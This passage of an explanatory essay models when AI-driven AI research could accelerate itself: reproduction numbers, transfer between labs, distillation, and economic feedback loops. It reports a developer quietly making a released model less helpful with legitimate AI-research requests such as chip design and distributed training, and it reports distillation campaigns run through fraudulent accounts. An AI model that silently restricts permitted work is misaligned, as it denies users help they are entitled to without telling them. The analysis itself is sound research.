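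They then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got contradictory answers. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. That suggests they were replacing labour with computing, and gives a σ of 2.58. But the models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the leading model, each experiment became more expensive, and the labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. That suggests they could not replace experiments with labour, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without more experiments.

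The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments each lab could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it were constant, but could distort both estimates if it changed over the years.

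Forethought's main answer to the shortage of chips is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same hardware. Whitfill and Wu's second approach undermines this, because a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the experiment and for the final model in the same proportion. If the lab uses the saved compute to build a more capable model, testing ideas for that model takes larger experiments, and the lab can run no more of them than before.

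Two of Forethought's other answers still hold despite this objection. Researchers can learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If AI becomes steadily better at this extrapolation, labs will learn more from each chip. Labs can also concentrate on scaffolds and prompts, which take little compute to test. The real disagreement seems to be about how much progress these two methods allow, and data on past spending are unlikely to settle it. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic in October 2026, but Anthropic's supply of chips was growing.

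Training compute could limit progress even if experiments did not, because some algorithms help only very large models. One study that Tadepalli uses accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributes all but a factor of about 2.6 to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that pattern holds, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could design excellent algorithms that nobody has enough computing power to use. Cunningham and colleagues plausibly reply that labs may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building ever larger models, and that a lab with fixed chips would look for other kinds.

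### Judgement, teamwork and temporary spurts

People can also be the scarce input. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to be worse at coming up with research ideas than at carrying them out. Two participants thought that producing ideas was easy and that telling good ones from bad was hard. If only people can judge ideas reliably, adding more AIs mostly gives those people more ideas to review.

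Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points to a limit on the speed of research that would remain after AI had replaced people altogether. Standard models omit this limit and let research go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. In a factory that makes robots, for example, no number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI experiments likewise contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. AI researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work, which is harder if copies of one model think alike, as Lambert also expects. Trammell suspects that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

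Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If such tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once but can't keep raising it indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

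One early result is some evidence against the loop accelerating by itself. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on spending on human labour diminished much less sharply. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how later models would do.

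Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall because AI helps with only some of the algorithms. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Repeatedly halving the computing used by the second process lowers the total from 100 to 75, 62.5 and 56.25, but never below 50. The first halving makes training 33% more efficient, the next 20% and the third 11%. Natural ceilings have the same effect. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect the largest spurts where checking an improvement takes few resources. A lab could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt and stop meeting it a few months later.

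### Fast growth below the threshold

Burtsev expresses the condition as a reproduction number, which is the boost to research that a better model actually delivers divided by how much harder further progress has become. In the earlier example, the AI loop contributed 0.6 and the figure for diminishing returns was 0.5, so the reproduction number is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, gains grow from round to round if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.56 is the same kind of ratio.

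Progress can be very fast even when the reproduction number is below 1. Hiring more people and buying more chips helps a lab find improvements sooner, but it also uses up the easy ones sooner, so the reproduction number stays the same in Burtsev's basic model. Weak feedback also adds speed. If outside research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, Jones's equation implies that a reproduction number of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, since the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.5). Growth then stays at the higher rate. A loop well below the threshold might therefore produce what METR estimated at Anthropic, which was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

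Full automation could bring more dramatic gains even as progress slows. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times as good in just under a year. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

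Crossing the threshold, conversely, may change nothing that anyone can see at first. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes six months to come back as better research. With that delay and a reproduction number of 1.05, an extra gain would need at least seven years to double through feedback, however many chips and staff the lab had. At 1.5 it could double in about ten months, and in about five if the lab also cut the delay to three months. A graph of a lab's progress would look almost the same just above the threshold as just below it, and buying more chips could easily produce a larger jump than either. To detect a crossing, someone would have to measure over several rounds whether each gain in research ability leads to a larger one. (Burtsev also extends the calculation to several labs that learn from one another.)

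The reproduction number can fall again as a lab runs out of ideas within its current approach. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, it rises modestly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches human level, but this brief episode still brings forward the arrival of human-level AI by 11 years. A new approach to building AI could start another episode.

The delay also limits how extreme an explosion can be. In Forethought's toy example, successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months, when progress would in theory become infinite. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that reaching infinity in a finite time requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. If every trip takes at least a day, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than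 exponential, because each trip may bring a larger percentage gain than the last. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not depend on the infinities in the simplest models, and the fact that nothing real can become infinite is no argument against it.

### Better at research or better at everything

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single number, as if a model that got better at AI research got equally better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability is what AI needs to improve algorithms, and broad capability is what makes it useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so a lab's models could keep getting better at making training cheaper while their ability to run a business or treat patients improved at an ordinary pace.

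The feedback loop would stop accelerating if each further gain in efficiency did less for broad capability than the one before. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) challenges the common expectation that superintelligence in every domain would soon follow the automation of AI research. One reason to doubt this is that people and models get good at most things through practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. For much of that work, the data do not exist. Simulations only partly solve this problem, because an AI researcher who does not understand a job cannot easily tell whether a simulation of it is realistic.

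The argument is strongest for work whose results are slow or hard to judge, and weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. Even a narrow acceleration could therefore cover a lot of valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine new materials and solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, with slow progress in messier fields.

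The separation might not last, because AI systems that were good only at improving algorithms could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. Models could then learn most jobs by doing them, much as people do, and the shortage of training data would matter far less. It is unknown whether a system trained mainly to improve benchmark scores could find such a method, but a narrow acceleration would give labs many more attempts.

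## Can the ecosystem take off when no single lab does?

A lab whose reproduction number is below 1 can't keep accelerating on its own feedback. But its discoveries can also speed up research at rival labs, and some of what those labs then discover can help the first lab in turn. Burtsev extends his model to several labs and finds that these exchanges can make up the shortfall. Gains can then grow across AI research as a whole, even though they would die away inside every lab on its own.

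### Adding up the gains

The calculation starts from a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each lab. The diagonal holds each lab's own reproduction number, and the other entries describe transfer between labs. For example, the entry in lab A's row and lab B's column is the boost that a gain at B gives to A's later research, divided by how quickly research is getting harder for A.

Suppose there are three labs. Each has a reproduction number of 0.6 and receives 0.25 from each of the other two.

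| Lab that benefits | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If all three labs improve by one unit, each gains 0.6 units in the next round from its own improvement and 0.5 from its rivals' improvements, for a total of 1.1. The following rounds bring 1.21 and 1.33, and the gains keep growing. A lab cut off from the others would gain 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.22. If transfer between labs were half as strong, each lab would gain 0.6 + 0.25, or 0.85, in the next round, and the gains would shrink toward zero in all three. In this example, gains grow only if a one-unit improvement at each rival adds more than 0.2 units to a lab's next round.

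Real labs differ, so their rows have different totals, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue determines how gains grow in the long run. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular mix of gains across the labs multiplies each round. After enough rounds, the mix with the largest factor dominates, and gains at every lab grow or shrink by that factor each round. In the example, that mix is an equal gain at every lab, and its factor is 1.1.

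Each round multiplies the differences between the labs by 0.35, the matrix's other eigenvalue. Suppose that only A improves, by one unit. A round later, A has 0.6 units and B and C have 0.25 each. After another round, A has about 0.49 and the others about 0.36 each. The total has grown from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, but A's lead over B has shrunk from 1 to 0.35 to 0.12. This resembles what Hanson expected in 2008, a whole sector that speeds up without any project pulling far ahead. The growth is also slow, since A's gain doesn't return to one unit until the twelfth round, which takes at least six years if a round takes six months.

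The reproduction number therefore depends on the boundary. It is 0.6 for A alone, 0.85 for A and B together, and 1.1 for all three. Widening the boundary cannot lower it, because no entry in the matrix is negative.

However, transfer has to flow in a loop. Suppose a leading lab has a reproduction number of 0.9 and learns nothing from its one follower, which has a number of 0.6 and receives 0.5 from the leader. The follower's row adds up to 1.1, but gains still die away because each round of the leader's gains is only nine tenths the size of the last, leaving less and less to pass on. The largest eigenvalue is 0.9, the same as without the follower. If the leader gets back just 0.1 from the follower, the eigenvalue rises to about 1.02 and gains begin to grow. A field in which everyone copies the leader may therefore be no closer to a takeoff than the leader is alone, but even a small return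 flow can be enough to start one.

### Three scenarios

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. Effort in the table is relative to a reference level, and the delay is how long a gain takes to improve further research. The last two columns show the number of years from 2026 until the first lab or bloc reaches each level.

| Scenario | Own reproduction numbers | Transfer | Effort | Delay | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
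|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | Leader at 1, others below | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | All below 1 | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | All below 1 | Uneven, strongest between the leading blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

All the parameters are illustrative, so the dates mean very little, but the order in which the scenarios finish is more interesting. The open ecosystem reaches superintelligence about four years before the closed labs, although it puts in a fifth less effort and its gains take longer to feed back. Global competition reaches human-level AI first because it puts in more effort, but the open ecosystem then overtakes it. Extra effort speeds up research from the start, whereas feedback compounds and so matters more for the later milestone.

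The advantage of openness comes from the strong transfer that Burtsev assumed. Effort, delay and the whole matrix also change between scenarios, so the results don't show how much a given amount of transfer helps. They still show that total spending on AI research is a poor guide to whether the field is near the threshold.

### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix describes small changes around the path the labs are already on, so it can show that an extra gain would grow at present, but not for how long. Burtsev's simulations account for this by recalculating the network's number as the labs advance and research gets harder. He states the threshold only for a network without delays, but in a linear system like this, delays slow the growth without changing the threshold.

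Linearity is a bigger problem, because it means gains from different labs add up. Ten labs with the same numbers as in the example would have a combined reproduction number of 0.6 + 9 × 0.25, or 2.85, just because there are ten of them. In practice, rival labs work on similar problems and often find the same improvements. A lab that has already found a way to halve its training costs gains little from a rival's paper on the same method. The transfer from each lab should therefore shrink as the number of labs grows, but nobody knows how quickly.

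The model also doesn't allow for one lab's progress harming another. A lab that pulls ahead can hire away its rivals' best researchers and outbid them for chips. A gain at lab A might then set lab B back more than B benefits by learning from it, and the matrix entry for A's effect on B would have to be negative.

Labs also partly control how much others learn from them. A company whose discoveries keep turning up in competitors' products has a reason to hide them, and perhaps to spend less on research. Burtsev assumes a lower level of effort in his open ecosystem, but the size of the reduction is a guess, like his other settings. Transfer between labs could be strong enough for amplification while the stakes are low, then weaken as labs notice how much they are giving away.

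### How ideas travel

Some discoveries spread even when a company publishes little about them, because rivals learn that something is possible and work out the rest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months, and some used several times less training compute.

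Ideas also flow from followers and outsiders to the leaders. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with far less computing power than OpenAI, has developed notable algorithms, and large companies still follow the academic literature. The Muon optimiser similarly began in a hobbyist contest and was later used to train large models. Such cases matter more for the ecosystem than the number of followers does, because the loop requires ideas to flow back to the leaders.

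Researchers carry ideas both to and from the leading labs when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, and many have moved from universities to companies with far more chips. The leaders probably gain more than they lose, because they can pay more. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Nobody seems to have measured how much hiring from a rival speeds up a lab's research.

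A lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and it would usually have to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could copy what works. This is decent evidence that outside ideas supplement a lab's own research rather than replace it.

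### How models travel

A company that releases a model's weights lets its rivals run, modify and learn from the model. American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models, but Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have been building products on Chinese open models. Using a model in a product is a weak form of transfer because it doesn't necessarily help anyone build a better model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a stronger case. The American lab Thinking Machines did the main training of its Inkling model independently, but started fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5.

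That technique is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require open weights, because anyone with access to a commercial model can collect its answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from Alibaba.

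Distillation can also be very fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, adds later allegations against operators affiliated with Alibaba, which bring the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's counts of other companies' behaviour, and they reveal little about what the companies gained from the exchanges.

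In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert tries to estimate the benefit. He thinks DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to make a noticeable difference. Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which other models' outputs can't supply. Lambert concludes that distillation is not a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' results.

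Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a lab match a given level of ability with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. But DeepSeek's distilled models scored lower than the original. Its R1 model scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A model distilled from R1 scored 62.1% with almost as many active parameters, and another scored 33.8% with about a twenty-fifth as many.

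A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Scores can't show which account is right, because a model that learned from Claude could get the same score as one that improved only through its developers' own work.

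The reproduction number depends more on whether the labs whose models were copied gain anything in return. Some of the benefit does return, because several Chinese labs release their weights and explain their methods in detail. Sequoia Capital describes a chain in which Chinese labs allegedly copy closed American models and release open weights, which American labs then use in training. This chain exists at least in outline, but Thinking Machines is not a leading lab. There is much less evidence about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have gained from Chinese models.

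### How research tools travel

Labs can also use a rival's model as a researcher. An engineer who has Claude debug her training code becomes more productive at research right away, even if her own company's model never improves at coding. This channel most closely matches the matrix's transfer entries.

Anthropic evidently takes it seriously. The safety document released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development and said that Fable 5 would be less effective at building frontier language models. The limits covered requests about AI chip design and systems for training across many machines, among others. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users would not have known when the limits applied. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers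 Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that after two days of protest, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible but did not remove them.

Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers complained the limits would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that anyone who really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement should let everyone except the leading lab use the best model for AI research. Both sides assumed that access to a rival's model makes a real difference to research. Neither measured the size of that difference, and 0.03% of traffic could be a trivial share of the world's AI research or some of its most valuable work.

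The contracts restrict rivals more than the software does. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. But the Fable 5 limits were not supposed to affect most coding, and much of a lab's daily work is ordinary coding, so a rival would probably still gain something from access.

The wider ecosystem would also get new models late. Anthropic's researchers already had Mythos Preview in March 2026, but Fable 5, which The Next Web (2026) calls a tamed, public version of Mythos, came out on 9 June. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra before its release, and if he is right, they probably had a similar head start. Three months is half of the feedback delay that Burtsev assumes in his main scenarios, so holding models back could slow an ecosystem's feedback considerably even if every model eventually reached everyone.

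Shared suppliers are a less obvious channel. If a lab helps a chipmaker improve the software for its chips, every other customer can benefit. A supplier can even be a rival of its customer. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to use computing capacity from SpaceX, which also develops AI models. But a supplier can sell each chip only once, so a lab that expands quickly may leave its competitors short. Overall, shared suppliers could increase or reduce transfer.

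### How far apart the labs are

If improvements spread easily, we might expect labs to stay close together. The gap between open and closed models is the easiest to track. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a public proprietary model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

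The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement. Major open models since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind at launch, with no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

Averages avoid some of this problem. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its capabilities index in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The result also depends on the kind of test. The page *Open-weight models* lists findings that open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind in reasoning about how to assemble furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to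 public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

The leading American companies were closer to one another. These are their index scores from late May 2026, with Moonshot's best open model at the time for comparison.

| Company | Model | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
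| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

About 4 points, or roughly one doubling of training compute, separate the four American companies, and their ranges overlap so heavily that even the order is uncertain. The gaps have not widened dramatically since. SCSP cites later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Artificial Analysis ranked that model fourth of 215 on its own index after the model's release in October.

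All these figures cover only public models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If leading labs keep their best models private for longer than before, the true gap could grow while the public gap stays the same.

There are other signs of growing secrecy. Google used to show users Gemini's reasoning, and early research on reasoning built on those records, but it later hid them. Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Meta has moved away from the open releases that its chief executive championed in 2024, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are another example. By contrast, Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, and Amazon released Ergo's weights in December 2026. Secrecy seems to be increasing mainly among the leading labs,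 where the most valuable improvements start.

### Why a lag does not measure transfer

A follower can stay a constant distance behind without learning anything from the leader. If two labs double their computing power every six months and get the same results from each chip, the one with a quarter of the other's computing power will always be exactly a year behind. Epoch AI suspects that something like this explains the fairly steady lag of Chinese and open models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and the overall ratio between rich and poor labs may not have changed much.

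The three equal labs at the start of this section show the reverse problem. They are level with one another whether transfer is 0.25, half that, or zero, but gains amplify only at 0.25. A chart of the gaps between these labs would therefore look the same above and below the threshold.

Scores also measure a lab's own model, whereas transfer concerns its research. A company whose best model is four months behind might use a rival's latest release for its daily work and so have research tools as good as the leader's. Another lab might use distillation to score highly on coding tests but lack the chips, data or experienced staff to find the next improvement itself. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere.

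No existing estimate fills in the matrix. The figure of 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' numbers already includes much of what labs learn from one another, so adding transfer to it would count some gains twice. A single lab's own figure is probably lower than 0.56.

Labs could start gathering better evidence by recording, for each improvement that makes their training more efficient, whether the idea came from their own staff, their own models or somewhere else, and how long it took to put into use. These records would show how much a lab depends on others, but not exactly how much it would gain if a rival became slightly better at research. A lab might get most of its ideas from outside and still lose little without any one rival, because several others would soon have published the same ideas.

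Sudden changes in access would help with that. The Fable 5 limits affected a small set of organisations from a known date. If their research slowed down compared with that of similar organisations, the difference would indicate how much Claude had been speeding it up, provided they did not switch to another company's model. The release of a strong open model allows a similar test of whether research speeds up when access widens.

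To estimate the largest eigenvalue, researchers would then have to check whether the faster work at the receiving lab later sped up research at the lab where the gain began. Burtsev lists transfer across organisations among the quantities that still need measuring. Competing companies hold most of the records, and a company that shared its own would show its rivals which of its ideas were worth copying.

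## Do chips, data and money belong inside the loop?

Even labs that share every idea need chips to test those ideas. The conditions considered so far hold the supply of chips fixed. Drawing the boundary around the economy puts a lab's purchases of chips and data inside the loop, because the money for them comes from earlier models' earnings or from investors who expect later models to earn money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year, which suggests that these purchases are large.

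Data are harder to place. Examples that a model writes for its successor belong to the software loop, while examples that a lab buys from doctors or programmers belong to the economic loop, as do records of how customers use a product. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of the bulk text used in early training was probably a one-time gain, whereas labs may be able to keep adding data for the later stages. Wide use of AI could also give labs some of the practice material on ordinary jobs that they now lack.

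### Three channels

To include these purchases, Cunningham and colleagues add economic output, *Y*, to their model. It can stand for a country's GDP or for the revenue of a single AI company, and the equations are the same. Acceleration is self-sustaining if three channels add up to more than 1:

*ac*/β + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *cy*(*e* + *k*)/β > 1

As before, β reflects how quickly good ideas run out. Each of the other letters is an elasticity, the percentage effect of a 1% increase:

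- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and *a* is the effect of capability on the yearly amount of new improvement.
- *y* is the effect of capability on revenue or output.
- *t* and *d* are the effects of training compute and data on capability.
- *e* and *k* are the effects on new improvement of experimental compute and of the compute that runs AI researchers.

The first term is the core research loop, in which better algorithms make AI a better researcher. In the second, AI earns money that buys training compute and data. In the third, the money buys compute for research. If AI had no effect on revenue, *y* would be zero and only the core loop would remain.

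Suppose β is 0.5, *c* is 2 and *a* is 0.15, so the core loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose also that each 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.1%.

| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Core research loop | 2 × 0.15 / 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Training compute and data | 0.1 × (2 + 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Research compute | 2 × 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

Progress accelerates, but it would slow down with a fixed stock of chips. This result depends on every 1% of extra revenue adding 1% to the yearly supply of new chips and data. If a rush of orders pushed up prices, so that 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more, the contributions of the two economic channels would halve and the total would drop to about 0.83.

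The middle channel does not involve algorithms. If it exceeded 1 by itself, progress would accelerate even without better algorithms, because bigger models would earn enough to pay for still bigger ones. Someone who defines recursive self-improvement as AI doing AI research would not count this, since the system would improve itself only in the sense that a profitable railway does when it spends its earnings on more track.

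### A company's budget and a country's GDP

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, but the figures they collect allow a rough estimate. The core loop is 0.56 on their figures, and the effect of training compute on capability is 6.5. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves two thirds for computing. With a return to research of 1, and ignoring data, the two economic channels together add about 10.8 times *y*, where *y* is the proportional increase in the budget from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The total then passes 1 if *y* is above about 4%.

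A single company looks able to pass the threshold easily. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled every year. Claude's 16-point gain between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took about a year and a half. At that growth rate, revenue would rise fivefold over the same period, or by about 10% per point. This estimate credits better models with all of the growth, although some of it came from customers who were slow to adopt what models could already do. A company's revenue also depends on staying ahead of its rivals, so it would gain less if they all improved together. Still, the company would pass the threshold if better models accounted for just under half of the growth.

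The whole economy is far from meeting the same condition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If models gain about 30 points in that time, as their recent pace suggests, each point would add less than 0.03% to output, under a hundredth of what the threshold requires.

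The two results differ because a company can grow by taking a larger share of the world's spending, which the world as a whole can't do. If AI revenue of $100 billion tripled every year, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's entire annual output, in a little over six years. Well before then, growth in AI spending would have to slow to the economy's growth rate, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility running "out of GDP". A company's loop could therefore accelerate for several years and then stall, even if every customer remained satisfied with the product.

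The company calculation also assumes that chips are for sale at a steady price. One lab can rent more computing power within weeks, but if the world's supply is fixed, it takes that capacity from other users. Its revenue then seems, from inside the lab, to have created more computing power, when it has only changed who uses the ecosystem's existing chips.

### Automation in several sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) developed the general theory behind the three-channel condition. In its model, research in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. The calculation is similar to the one for labs that learn from one another, but with industries instead of companies. There is also an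 economic loop, because higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same four economists calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI takes over just 13% of the tasks in every sector. Taking over 8% is enough to double long-run growth, so the effect is far from proportional. A task in chip research counts for several times as much as a task in producing ordinary goods, because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns.

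Production alone could not bring the threshold so low. If labour earns 60% of income and machines take over 13% of its tasks, the share of income going to inputs that investment can increase rises from 40% to about 48%. Doubling all those inputs would then raise output by only 39%. The rest has to come from research that lets each dollar of investment buy more AI work.

In the simulation that has attracted the most attention, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. Ord's argument about delays implies that real output could not follow that path to its end. The more interesting result is how little automation the other sectors need. This fits the earlier estimate that fully automated software research would be close to the threshold on its own, so a small contribution from chips and investment could be enough to cross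 it.

The result depends most on how tasks combine. The model behind these figures uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one task can always make up for less of another. If AI takes over 13% of the tasks in making something and becomes a thousand times as productive at them, output under Cobb-Douglas rises to about 2.5 times its original level. A millionfold improvement would raise it to six times that level, and there is no upper limit. If the product instead needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise by only 15%, even if AI does its 13% instantly and the freed workers help with the rest.

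Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important and that the six-year calculation leaves them out. In their paper, explosive growth can survive bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. As AI work becomes abundant, each extra unit is worth less, and only a steady supply of newly automated tasks can restore its value. Nobody knows how quickly AI will take over new tasks, and a shortage of good data on ordinary jobs would slow the process.

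Two other assumptions deserve some caution. The simulation starts with software research completely automated, although people at the labs still set the direction. It also takes the returns to research from history, when people did the work, and chip research may not keep its unusually good record as components approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an explosion starting only just above the threshold could take many decades. The 13% figure therefore describes only the shape of growth in a simple economy and can't be used to predict when an explosion would happen.

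### How long each loop takes to turn

Forethought's three loops (software, chip design and chip production) produce three kinds of intelligence explosion. The narrowest is the software explosion, and the next adds better chip technology. The widest, a "full-stack" explosion, also adds chip production, which involves factories, mines and power stations.

| Loop | Typical time for one turn | What takes the time |
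|---|---|---|
| Software | Days for a scaffold, months for a new model | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip design | Two years or more, and falling | Design, manufacture, testing, installation |
| Chip production | Several years | Building factories and their equipment |

The three-channel condition tests whether gains grow from round to round, but it doesn't account for how long a round takes. Suppose the software loop turns every six months and multiplies a gain by 1.1 each time, while the chip-design loop turns every two years and multiplies it by 1.4. After six years, the software loop has multiplied the original gain by about 3.1 and the chip loop by about 2.7. The software loop is ahead, despite its smaller multiplier, because it has completed twelve rounds to the chip loop's three. Cunningham and colleagues focus on the core research loop partly because the larger economic loops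 will be slower.

If software gains fade without new chips, a chip loop that takes years per cycle sets the pace of any lasting acceleration, however fast the software part of each cycle is.

### AI that designs chips

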